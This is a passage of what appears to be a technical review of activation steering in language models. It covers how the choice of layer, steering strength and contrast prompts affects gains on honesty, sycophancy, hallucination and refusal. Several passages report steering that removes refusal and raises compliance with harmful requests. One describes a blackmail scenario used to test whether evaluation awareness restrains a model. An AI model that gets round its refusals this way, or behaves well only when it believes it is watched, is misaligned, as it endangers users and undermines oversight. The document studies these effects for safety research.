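For most combinations in multiple choice, the drop from 32 to 22 points overstates the loss from choosing the layer by d′. Across combinations, the median gap between the full sweep and the highest-d′ layer is 4 points, or two of the 50 test questions, and the two methods tie in five combinations. In another combination, sycophancy in Llama, steering at the highest-d′ layer lowered the score from 86% to 82%, while the full sweep raised it only to 88%. These scores differ by at most three questions, so this is weak evidence of harm.

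A layer can separate the contrast pairs well without being a good place to steer. For hallucination, the highest-d′ layer had a d′ between 5 and 6, but steering there gained only 24 points on average across the three models, while the full sweep gained 49. In Llama the scores were 48% and 80%, a difference of 16 questions. These gaps are too large to be noise. For survival instinct, the highest d′ was below 2, yet steering at that layer recovered 95% of the total gain.

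The token position used to record activations matters as much as the layer. With vectors from the last token of the response, even the full sweep gained much less. In Qwen, d′ was also highest in layers 24 to 30 for three behaviours, although the best layers were 14 to 18. Vectors from the last token before the response had by far the highest d′, up to 29, while d′ never exceeded 7 for vectors averaged over the response. Yet the layer with the highest d′ was a more reliable choice with the averaged vectors. Comparing d′ between vectors built in different ways would therefore be misleading.

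These gains measure control over a behaviour, not safety. Hundia and colleagues steered towards each behaviour, so a gain on hallucination means that the model hallucinated more. A layer where a vector strengthens hallucination may also be a good one for weakening it, but they did not test this. The comparison also understates how much a bad choice of layer would reduce the gain, because both ways of choosing a layer are sensible.

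Another predictor is linear accessibility, which Billa found to correlate with the effect of steering across layers in Gemma 2 2B. The rank correlations were 0.72 to 0.87 for five kinds of completion. Both accessibility and the steering effect tend to rise with depth, and after correcting for this the correlation over all five was 0.51. For four of the five, steering at the layer with the highest accessibility worked as well, or nearly as well, as steering at the best layer. However, the measure needs a single correct token, so it cannot be applied directly to sycophancy or to honesty in free-form answers.

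Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, argue that separation is the wrong thing to measure. They take the difference vector of each contrast pair, treat these vectors as points, and compute the length of the shortest network of lines that connects them all. They report that this method gives more effective steering than choosing layers by separation, and needs no held-out validation. *Where to Steer* (2026) trains a predictor to choose a layer for each prompt. If the best layer varies from prompt to prompt, the single layer chosen by a sweep won't be the best one for some prompts, even when it scores well on average.

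### Disagreement between methods in SteeringSafety

If a behaviour had one narrow best layer, different steering methods should work best at that layer. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) reports the settings selected for five methods on the same targets. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), PCA and LAT add a vector, while DIM and ACE remove a direction. The targets were two kinds of hallucination, two kinds of social bias, and refusal, which the researchers tried to remove to see how easily a model would comply with harmful requests.

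The search for each method covered every second layer from 25% to 80% of the model's depth. For methods that add a vector, it also covered whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. It excluded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, then selected the remaining setting with the best validation score.

The chosen layer varied a lot from method to method. For hallucinated facts in Llama 3.1 8B, it was 8, 10, 14, 16 or 24, depending on the method. Across the three main models, the earliest and latest layers chosen for the same target were 9 apart on average, compared with about 11 for five layers drawn at random from the same grids.

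Part of this disagreement doesn't matter, because the layer has a different role in each method. DIM takes its direction from one layer but removes it at every layer, and LAT adds vectors at several layers. Many of the layer choices also barely changed the score. CAA, for example, never raised compliance with harmful requests above about 4% on the validation prompts, so its "best" layer for removing refusal was mostly due to chance.

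The methods that had a large effect used much more similar layers. DIM and ACE raised compliance in Llama 3.1 8B to 80% and 65%, using layers 12 and 14. Both start from a difference in means, which makes similar layers more likely. PCA and LAT build their vectors differently, but when Siu and colleagues lifted the limit on side effects, these methods reached 52% and 58% at layers 10 and 14. All four effective settings in this model therefore fall between layers 10 and 14.

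For methods that add a vector, the chosen strength was often at one end of the tested range, 3 or −3. This was true of 42 of the 75 choices made under the limit on side effects, counting two smaller Qwen models. Another 20 were at 1 or −1, and 13 were at 2 or −2. In the 42 cases at the ends of the range, a strength outside it may work better. The reported gain may then understate what the method can do, and the chosen layer may not be the best at a more suitable strength.

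This probably happened with refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Five of the six choices used a strength of 3 or −3, and compliance stayed below 4%. Lifting the limit on side effects changed none of these choices, so that limit wasn't keeping the strength down. Siu and colleagues had scaled every vector to length one, so a strength of 3 adds a vector of length 3 regardless of the size of the model's activations. The most likely explanation is that the strengths tried were too low for these two models, in which case the low scores are weak evidence about CAA, PCA or LAT. The layer search also reached the edge of its range, with a third of the choices in Gemma falling on layer 6, the earliest layer tried.

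Siu and colleagues tuned the layer, yet they conclude that strong steering still depends on the combination of method, model and target. They measure effectiveness as the improvement in score divided by the largest improvement possible, so a rise from 80% to 84% counts as 20%. DIM and ACE exceeded 50% for removing refusal in every model except Gemma, while no method reached 20% for reducing bias. CAA and PCA improved accuracy on factual questions by about half in Llama, but no method improved it much in Gemma or Qwen. Supporters of the generality view can fairly cite these differences, although the narrow range of strengths may explain some of them.

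### Honesty across layers and truthfulness across heads

A researcher who is unsure of the best layer can spread the edit over many. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, did this with a bell curve, where the strength at layer ℓ is

α(ℓ) = exp(−(ℓ − m)² / 2s²)

The edit is strongest at layer m and fades on either side at a rate set by s. It was tested on MASK, a benchmark in which a model is first asked neutrally what it believes and then pressured to say something else. The model counts as honest if its two answers agree. The comparison method used a single layer and strength, tuned for each of seven models.

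Spreading the edit across layers beat both no steering and steering at a tuned single layer in most of the seven models. The paper gives the number of models where it beat single-layer steering as both five and six. The table shows honesty scores, in per cent, for the models where single-layer steering did worst and best.

| Model | Unsteered | Tuned single layer | Spread over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
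| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

In both Qwen models, steering at the single layer that did best in tuning left the model less honest than no steering. Góral and colleagues tuned on a quarter of the benchmark and reported scores on all of it, which should have favoured the tuned layer. In Mistral, steering at the single layer gained about 22 points, compared with 14 from spreading the edit across layers. Spreading the edit seems to protect against a bad choice of layer, but to yield a smaller gain when a very good layer exists.

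In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the bell curve did better than a random or even distribution over layers, and better than a flat band around the best single layer, when all had the same total steering strength. Placement therefore matters as well as total strength. The comparison did not include a single-layer edit with the same total, so some of the bell curve's advantage over the single layer may come from stronger steering overall.

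Methods that edit attention heads face a similar choice with many more options. Inference-time intervention (ITI) picks heads with linear classifiers, but in *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the relevant information is often too entangled for linear classifiers to identify the right heads. For each head, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses the head's output and then reconstructs it. The training also pushes true and false answers apart in the compressed form. They rank heads by the probability that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one.

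In Qwen 2.5 7B, the 48 heads that REAL ranked highest barely overlapped with the 48 that ITI selected. Across the models tested, REAL improved truthfulness scores relative to ITI by 20% on average and by 81.5% in the best case. Some of this improvement may come from steering strength, because REAL pushes the highest-ranked heads hardest. Still, Li and colleagues had already obtained a large gain in LLaMA-7B with heads chosen by linear classifiers, so probably more than one set of heads works, and some sets work much better than others.

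### A broad band with exceptions

The next table collects the layers that worked best where steering had a clear effect.

| Target and source | Model | Best layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five behaviours, multiple choice (Hundia and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 11–18, and 20 for sycophancy | 34–63% |
| Honesty under pressure (Góral and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 31% |
| Removing refusal, DIM and ACE (Siu and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 12–14 | 38–44% |
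| Removing refusal, DIM and ACE (Siu and colleagues) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 15–19 | 54–68% |
| Resisting manipulative instructions (Eshuijs and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B | 8–13 | 31–50% |
| Factual next words (Billa) | Gemma 2 2B | about 22–25 | 85–96% |

For honesty, refusal and similar behaviours, steering seems to work well across a band of perhaps five to eight layers. Moving a layer or two within the band usually reduces the gain by a few points, but outside it the gain can vanish or reverse. A band this wide also fits Raj's finding that gains from a search over all layers barely shrank on new questions, since a search is unlikely to pick a layer that did well only by chance when its neighbours do almost as well. The evidence for a band is weakest for hallucination and truthfulness, where layers or heads chosen by different reasonable rules gave very different gains.

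Researchers can usually choose a layer in the band without looking at test results. With vectors averaged over the response, choosing by d′ alone was enough in most cases, and trying the three layers with the highest d′ on validation questions recovered nearly all the gain a full sweep would find. On the tuning view, this means the layer takes little work to tune. On the justified-set view, researchers can use d′ to decide which layers belong in a multiverse analysis before anyone has seen a safety score, provided they also include some layers with low d′ for behaviours such as hallucination.

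## How much the gain depends on the strength

Stronger steering usually increases the safety gain up to a point, after which the gain shrinks because the model's text deteriorates. Researchers use strengths that differ several-fold between models of similar size. The strength with the best truthfulness score can also damage abilities that the truthfulness test doesn't cover. In one study, it cut a model's accuracy on school maths from 49% to 16%. Some of the effect may not depend on the steering vector's direction, because strong steering in almost any direction can change a model's answers.

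### What the theory predicts

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives the effect of the steering strength α in a simplified language model. The model's vocabulary is split into separate groups of tokens, one per concept, and a token is more likely after a context from its own group. The model has one vector for each context and converts it directly into next-token probabilities, which match those in its training data exactly. The steering vector is the mean vector of contexts that belong to the target concept minus the mean vector of contexts that don't.

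Under these assumptions, steering changes the probability p(z) of each token z to

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(αM(z))

where M(z) is the average log-probability of the token after target contexts minus its average log-probability after the other contexts. The table gives an invented example with three tokens, where the target concept is joy.

| α | "ecstatic" (M = 1.5) | "glad" (M = 0.5) | "table" (M = −0.5) | Both joy words |
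|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% | 97.5% |

As the steering strength α grows, the probability of "glad" rises and then falls. A token gains probability only while its M is above the probability-weighted average M of all tokens, and this average rises with α. Most tokens therefore peak at some strength, and tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than tokens inside it. The total probability of the concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, but the model's choice of words narrows until a few tokens dominate.

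Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small α, the rise in cross-entropy is approximately

ΔCE ≈ ½ α² V

where V is the variance of M(z) across the tokens the model might produce, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage but only roughly doubles the effect on the concept. The formula contains no term that could make the damage negative, because a model that already fits its data perfectly can only get worse.

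Real models have many layers and rescale the activations before each one. When α is very large, the added vector outweighs the original activation, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. The damage then levels off because the text can't become any less relevant to the prompt. Results from experiments on 11 language models and 12 concepts mostly matched the predicted curves. At α = 200, steering towards "evil" made tokens such as "murderous" and "deadly" the most likely, whatever the question. In some cases the most likely token was a punctuation mark instead, and the measured presence of the concept fell.

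A safety score can therefore rise and then fall even though the concept keeps getting stronger. For example, the product of truthfulness and informativeness starts to fall when further steering lowers informativeness by a larger proportion than it raises truthfulness.

The paper proposes first finding α*, the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, and then searching between 0 and α* for the strength that brings out the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy below a set limit. Raj applies the same principle by limiting lost accuracy. There is no formula for α*, so the researcher has to run the model to find it. The peaks also differ between prompts, so any fixed strength will be too weak for some questions and too strong for others.

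### The same α at different layers

Activations usually get longer with depth, which lowers the relative strength of a given vector at later layers:

relative strength = |α| · ‖v‖ / typical ‖h‖

Suppose a steering vector has length 2 and α is 5, so the researcher adds a vector of length 10. If activations at one layer typically have length 20, the relative strength is 0.5. If activations at a later layer typically have length 100, the relative strength there is 0.1. When the added vector is at right angles to the activation, it turns the activation by 27 degrees at the earlier layer and by 6 degrees at the later one. The layers that follow rescale the activation before using it, so the size of this turn matters more than the length of the added vector. To turn the activation by 27 degrees at the later layer, the researcher would need α = 25.

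The length of a raw difference-in-means vector often grows with depth too, which offsets some of the mismatch. Siu and colleagues removed this offset in SteeringSafety by rescaling every vector to length one.

A single typical activation length per layer is a reasonable yardstick. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured activations on TruthfulQA answers in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. After the first three layers, the standard deviation of activation lengths within a layer was at most 8.5% of their mean.

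Researchers can easily confuse absolute and relative strength. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, each with its own direction. For each of 100 features, they looked for the smallest coefficient on a fixed grid that raised the refusal rate by 10 points. At layer 22, 73 features reached this threshold. At layer 24, so many answers became incoherent that Khan and colleagues left the layer out of their main analysis. They attribute this to the length of the activations, about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, which they say made steering with the same grid of coefficients about 2.5 times stronger.

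This difference is only in absolute strength. If the coefficient multiplies the typical activation length, a coefficient of 1 adds a vector of length 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, and the relative strength is 1 at both. The paper's formula doesn't include this scaling. Without it, the added vector is equally long at both layers, so its relative strength is 2.5 times lower at layer 24. Relative strength is not higher at layer 24 in either case, so something else probably contributed to the collapse. Layer 24 is the second-to-last layer in this model, which leaves almost no later processing to absorb the change.

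The same relative strength can also have different effects on different features. At layer 20, 88 of the 100 features reached the threshold, but the coefficient they needed ranged from 2 to 10. Features whose directions lay close to many others tended to need smaller coefficients. This relationship was weak in Gemma 2 2B at that layer (rank correlation −0.29) and stronger in the 9B version (−0.55). The coefficients are probably somewhat too high, because Khan and colleagues counted refusals by keyword and missed about four in ten.

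### Sweeps of truthfulness and its side effects

Dalili and colleagues compared their own method, COBRAS, with several older ones, including contrastive activation addition (CAA) and inference-time intervention (ITI). CAA, ITI and RepE add a fixed direction to the activation, while ODESteer moves the activation in small steps and recomputes the direction at each step. For the older methods, Dalili and colleagues took ranges of strengths from the ODESteer paper: 3 to 4 for Mistral 7B, 4 to 6 for Llama 3.1 8B, 13 to 16 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 20 to 23 for Falcon 7B. They also tried a strength of 1 and reported the best result for each model and task. The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative.

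| Model | Unsteered | RepE | ITI | CAA | ODESteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 28.7 | 32.8 | 37.9 | 32.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.9 | 36.1 | 47.3 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 43.9 | 53.6 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 69.2 |

Even with a separate strength for each model, CAA gained 26 points in Mistral and only 3 in Qwen. On a test of 817 questions, reporting the best of a handful of strengths could add a point or two by luck. Such luck could explain the small gains with RepE, but not the large ones in Mistral and Llama.

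The best strength for truthfulness was not always good for helpfulness. On UltraFeedback, a set of general requests, a reward model compared each steered answer with the unsteered one. As the strength rose, ODESteer won far fewer comparisons in Mistral and Llama. CAA was steadier and often improved, while ITI changed gradually. Dalili and colleagues chose the strength separately for each task, so the best scores for truthfulness and helpfulness may come from different strengths. An operator who wants both might not get them with a single setting.

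They found that scores fell much more on school maths (GSM8K), which none of the methods was meant to affect. The next table shows scores for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, with steering fitted to TruthfulQA.

| Method | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.7 | 61.6 | 43.0 |
| CAA | 15.8 | 59.8 | 61.0 |
| CAA with gate | 48.9 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| COBRAS | 1.3 | 48.5 | 68.1 |
| COBRAS with gate | 47.7 | 61.6 | 63.6 |

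The gate reduces the strength when a prompt's activation lies far from the examples used to build the steering. It restored nearly all the lost accuracy and kept most of the truthfulness gain, so the damage came largely from steering maths questions as strongly as questions about misconceptions. However, the gate may partly detect the format of the prompt. The maths and MMLU prompts contained five worked examples, which made them easy to tell apart from TruthfulQA prompts. A maths problem asked in the style of TruthfulQA might still be steered at full strength.

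The gate also has a threshold to choose. In Llama, a slightly looser threshold raised COBRAS's truthfulness score from 65.5% to 69.2% but lowered its maths accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. In Mistral, maths accuracy stayed near 36% at every threshold tried.

Small changes in strength matter little near the best value. COBRAS uses its own strength scale, which sets how far it moves the activation. In Llama, values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.65 all gave truthfulness scores between 67% and 69%, while values closer to 1 did worse. The best value was about 0.7 in Mistral and 0.4 in Qwen. As the tuning view predicts, good settings are next to other good settings, but the maths results show that a flat peak on one test does not guarantee that a strength is safe to use.

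### Effect against text quality

Choosing a strength by a score that ignores text quality can lead to one that is far too high. In Falcon, CAA lowered the average toxicity score from 0.26 to 0.08, the lowest of any method Dalili and colleagues tried in that model. But it also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, from 15 to 76.

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) considered both the effect of steering and the quality of the text. Its method steers several layers at once, using sparse-autoencoder features whose directions agree from layer to layer. The paper tested coefficients from −4 to 2 on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and measured text quality by dividing the perplexity of the steered text by that of the unsteered text. It reported the coefficient with the largest effect among those with a ratio from 0.01 to 1.5.

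CircuitSteer had an acceptable setting in all eight combinations of model and dataset, while ITI had one in only five. Where ITI worked, it sometimes had a much larger effect. In Llama, it lowered the probability of sycophantic answers by 0.36 with almost no change in perplexity, while CircuitSteer lowered it by 0.16 with a perplexity ratio of 1.37. In Gemma, only CircuitSteer reduced sycophancy by more than the minimum of 0.02, and some of the other methods increased it.

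On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, CircuitSteer's perplexity ratio stayed close to 1 over the whole range of coefficients, while the ratios for RepE and for CAA at several layers passed 1.5 at moderate coefficients. Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that CircuitSteer is easier to tune, but the coefficients may not be comparable across methods. CircuitSteer averages directions that usually have length one, so its vectors are short, whereas a raw difference between activations can be many times longer. CircuitSteer's ratio could therefore have stayed close to 1 because it changed the activations less at the same coefficient.

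Plotting the effect directly against text quality avoids this problem, because the scale of the coefficient no longer matters. When Saadatinia and colleagues did this with a language model as judge, CAA's largest reductions in toxicity came only where fluency fell sharply, while CircuitSteer preserved more fluency. This is better evidence for their method than the flat curve. However, the window's lower limit is loose enough to include a CircuitSteer setting in Llama with a ratio of 0.12, and text that much more predictable than normal may well be repetitive.

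The strongest steering is not necessarily the most useful, even when the aim is to produce bad behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo 2 7B towards faults such as contradicting a source text, then used the answers to train a detector for those faults. They measured how well the detector separated real faulty answers from good ones (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance). The study is one of the few to vary layer and strength together, though it did not measure a safety gain.

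To train detectors of unfaithful answers, Deshpande and colleagues steered with a version of CAA that uses vectors of length one, trying six strengths from 7 to 19 at each of four layers. In 12 of the 24 settings, the detector trained on steered examples was better than one trained on examples obtained by prompting. The researchers had chosen the four layers because they looked promising, so the success rate over all layers could be lower. The best setting, a strength of 9 at layer 6, gave an AUROC of 0.692. Steering every layer at a strength of 0.7 gave 0.697, so even within one model, a strength (α) means little unless the researcher also states how many layers it applies to.

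In a wider test of four methods and four faults, with steering at every layer, 29 of 112 settings beat prompting. For unfaithfulness, settings that produced the fault more reliably tended to result in worse detectors (correlation −0.57). Stronger steering generally made the answers less coherent and more alike, which fits the narrowing of word choice in the theory.

### Direction or disturbance

Strong steering may change a model's answers just by disturbing the model, whatever the direction. To isolate the effect of the direction, researchers compare the steering vector with matched control directions, as Raj did. These controls can be norm-matched (equally long), label-shuffled, or output-matched (changing the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the steering vector does).

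Length alone is an imperfect match, because a model may hardly react to one direction and react violently to another. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, matched the output instead. They ran the model on neutral prompts and measured the KL divergence between its predictions with and without steering:

κ = average of Σ p(z) log [p(z) / p_steered(z)]

The sum runs over possible next tokens, and κ is zero if steering changes nothing. When steering is weak, κ grows with the square of the strength, so a direction with κ = 0.025 needs about twice the strength to reach 0.1. Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every direction until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11. They did this without looking at the behaviour they wanted to test, so no direction gained an advantage from being tuned on that behaviour.

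The main test used a CAA vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3 14B, with 128 questions. On average, steering raised the log-odds of the non-flattering answer by 4.23. The table compares this with three sets of 320 output-matched controls. The last column counts controls whose cosine similarity with the CAA vector was at least 0.5.

| Controls | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat CAA | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
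|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random mixes of the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

CAA clearly beat the random directions, but they still had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of CAA's. About a quarter of the apparent gain could therefore have come from almost any disturbance of that size. In Raj's tests, however, the controls had an average effect close to zero, possibly because Raj steered both towards and away from each behaviour. A shift that every disturbance causes would then count as a gain in one case and a loss in the other, and the two would cancel.

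CAA did not beat the shuffled-label controls at the 1% level that Luo and colleagues had set in advance (p = 0.016). But all four controls that beat it were near-copies of its steering vector, with cosine similarities above 0.8. If every contrast pair differed in the same direction, for example, swapping labels could only shorten or reverse the average difference, so after rescaling, every shuffled vector would be either the steering vector or its opposite. Real pairs agree less than this, but adding more pairs does not solve the problem, because rescaling cancels the shortening.

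Luo and colleagues predict the overlap from the contrast pairs alone:

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

Here dᵢ is the difference between the activations in pair i, u is the steering vector scaled to length one, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. A approximates the standard deviation of the cosine similarity between shuffled vectors and the real one. In the main test, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the simulated standard deviation was never below 0.44. If a multiverse analysis uses shuffled labels as its null, the p-value is still valid as long as the labels are interchangeable under the null. But a good steering vector is then compared with near-copies of itself, so a failure to outperform them is weak evidence against it.

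In the same data, the general direction mattered much more than the exact one. Reversing the CAA vector changed the effect from 4.23 to −3.90, but directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees) had 73% of CAA's effect on average. Luo and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model. If the pattern holds more widely, a steering vector can work well even if it is a poor estimate of the concept's true direction, so a good score is little evidence that the researcher has found that direction.

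A vector can also have a specific but unintended effect. Luo and colleagues tested their vectors in Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek V2 Lite on 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and another in which the user was right. Steering improved both models' scores on both measures when the user was wrong. In three of these four cases, it also made them worse when the user was right, which suggests that the vector partly made the model contradict users. But in DeepSeek's free answers, human raters found that steering raised the rate of correct facts by 17 points when the user was wrong, with no loss when the user was right. Qwen's rate rose by less than 2 points.

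Researchers can steer a model to suppress evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested. If the model then behaves worse, they may conclude that its good behaviour was partly for show. The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's version of this experiment on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. According to gentic.news, control vectors built from contrast pairs unrelated to alignment changed the model's behaviour as much as the evaluation-awareness vectors did. If so, a change in the blackmail rate under steering is not enough to show that awareness of the test had been restraining the model.

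Steering in a random direction can also weaken a chat model's refusals. The share of an effect that comes from merely disturbing the model evidently varies a great deal between tests, so controls that had no effect on two-option questions are weak evidence about a long scenario in which the model acts on its own. Researchers need to run the controls on the same test as the steering vector, at a strength that disturbs the model equally. They also need many controls, because a single unrelated vector may have an unusually large or small effect by chance.

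## How much the gain depends on the prompts

Steering experiments use prompts in the contrast pairs that produce the vector, in the system message or other text around each test question, and in the question itself. Different contrast pairs can produce very different vectors, but the choice of pairs changes the average gain only a little. The text around the question can matter more, especially when it changes how the model behaves without steering. It is still unclear how often ordinary rewording of a question undoes steering, because the main study of wording used programs that search for damaging versions. Even when the average gain is positive, steering can make the answers to many individual questions worse.

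### Seven kinds of contrast prompt

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better contrast prompts make contrastive activation addition (CAA) more reliable. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-option questions, each set about a different behaviour or attitude. Each pair of prompts needed at least one of three elements to make its two texts differ: a filled-in answer, as in the original method; an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour; or five worked examples. This gives seven possible combinations.

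They built each vector from 250 samples and added it at layer 13 with a strength of 1. On 500 new questions per behaviour, they measured

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where y⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour and y⁻ is the other answer. A logit is the model's raw score for a token, and m is the log-odds of y⁺ against y⁻. The effect of steering on a question is the change in m.

All seven kinds of prompt raised m on average over the 36 behaviours, and none clearly did better than the others. But steering lowered m on about a third of the questions, making the intended answer less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

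In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), the behaviour being steered mattered much more than the kind of prompt. The share of reversals was between 29% and 43% for every kind of prompt. For the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, 10% to 23% of questions were reversals, and the average effect was between 2.1 and 3.2, enough to raise a probability of 50% to about 90% or more. For the six hardest, about half of the questions were reversals, and the average effect was negative for some kinds of prompt. Behaviours that responded well to one kind of prompt mostly responded well to the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types.

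The agreement was much weaker for individual questions. The vector built from worked examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others, so it tended to help on questions where they did not. In a specification curve of average gains, the kind of contrast prompt would look like a minor choice, even though it partly determines which users get worse answers.

The vectors also pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Vectors from prompts that shared several elements were the most similar. A similarity of 0.07 is an angle of 86 degrees, so at least one of the two vectors must be 43 degrees or more away from any single "true" direction for the behaviour. Braun interprets this to mean that each kind of prompt gives a different linear approximation of something nonlinear. This also fits Luo and colleagues' finding that directions only loosely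 aligned with a steering vector kept much of its effect.

The comparison covers only one model and has two other weaknesses. Braun and colleagues added each vector without rescaling it, so kinds of prompt that produce shorter vectors steer more weakly at the same α. According to the thesis, the test format may also favour vectors built from prompts in the original format.

### Enough examples, and consistent ones

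A vector built from very few contrast pairs depends heavily on which pairs the researcher draws. Braun built vectors from random subsets of a set of 500 pairs and compared them with the vector from all 500. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly inflated because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference vector. Still, 100 to 150 pairs seem to be enough for most behaviours when the prompts have the answer filled in.

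Prompts with an instruction and no filled-in answer needed far fewer pairs to produce a stable vector, meaning one that more data would not change much. Ten pairs usually gave a similarity above 0.95, probably because every pair contained the same two contrasting instructions. Yet these vectors steered no more reliably than the others, so a stable vector does not necessarily control the behaviour well.

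Consistency between pairs was a better guide to whether a vector would work. Braun measured how closely each pair's difference in activations dᵢ pointed in the direction of the steering vector v:

directional agreement = (1/N) Σ cos(dᵢ, v)

Higher agreement and higher d′, the measure of separation that Hundia and colleagues later used to choose layers, both went with larger effects and fewer reversals. When the differences disagree, they partly cancel in the average, which makes the steering vector shorter. For the most steerable behaviours, the typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, an agreement of roughly 0.5. For the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, an agreement below about 0.25.

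Cancellation also shortens the steering vector, which could explain some of the smaller effects at a fixed strength of 1. The shorter vector is less likely to explain the reversals, since a weaker push in the right direction would usually still help.

The relationship also holds in newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested CAA on 38 datasets, including five on truthfulness and seven on safety, in six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

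SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of the h⁺ + total variance of the h⁻)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are again the activations for the two kinds of text. In each model, the ratio's correlation with the effect of steering was between 0.69 and 0.82. The overall correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for either the layer or the dataset. In simulated activations, where the true direction was known, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how accurately the average difference recovered that direction. This suggests that contrast prompts work well when they isolate the behaviour from everything else that varies between texts.

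A vector that separates the two kinds of text well can still steer the model the opposite way. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies 15 combinations of model and concept in which this happens. Reversing the sign of such vectors in inference-time intervention (ITI) improved steering by up to 138%. Researchers therefore need to check the direction of the effect on some steered outputs, or on later activations, as that paper does.

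Ordinary differences in how researchers word their examples may matter little. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) builds vectors that change which software tool a model calls. Paraphrasing the example requests or changing the names in them had little effect on steering, while ambiguous requests weakened it most. This fits the idea that examples need to express the target clearly and that their exact words matter less, though choosing a tool is a narrower task than being truthful.

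### How an average gain can hide reversals

Reversals are easy to miss in an average. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the honest answer by 1, but also adds 1.5 to the log-odds of "Yes" against "No". Then m rises by 2.5 (1 + 1.5) when the honest answer is "Yes", but falls by 0.5 (1 − 1.5) when it is "No". The table shows six invented questions, with the probability of the honest answer in brackets.

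| Honest answer | m without steering | Change | m with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −2.0 (12%) | +2.5 | +0.5 (62%) |
| Yes | −0.5 (38%) | +2.5 | +2.0 (88%) |
| Yes | +1.0 (73%) | +2.5 | +3.5 (97%) |
| No | +0.3 (57%) | −0.5 | −0.2 (45%) |
| No | +1.0 (73%) | −0.5 | +0.5 (62%) |
| No | +2.0 (88%) | −0.5 | +1.5 (82%) |

The average change in m is +1, and the average probability of an honest answer rises from 57% to 73%. The model prefers the honest answer on five questions, up from four. But half of the questions are reversals. In one reversal, the model switches from the honest answer to the dishonest one. In the other two, it only becomes less sure of the honest answer, so counting reversals overstates how many answers become dishonest.

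Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found biases of this kind in real models. They tested CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 datasets that included TruthfulQA and a sycophancy test. They measured m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the results, and called its slope steerability. In several datasets, almost half of the individual questions had a negative slope, which means that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

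Part of the reason was the form of the answer. Tan and colleagues had balanced the contrast pairs so that "Yes" and "No", and the letters A and B, stood for the target behaviour equally often, but steering still tended to work better when "Yes" was the target answer. With A and B, which letter worked better varied between datasets. Balancing the pairs is therefore not enough to prevent reversals. These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but little in others, so some reversals must have other causes.

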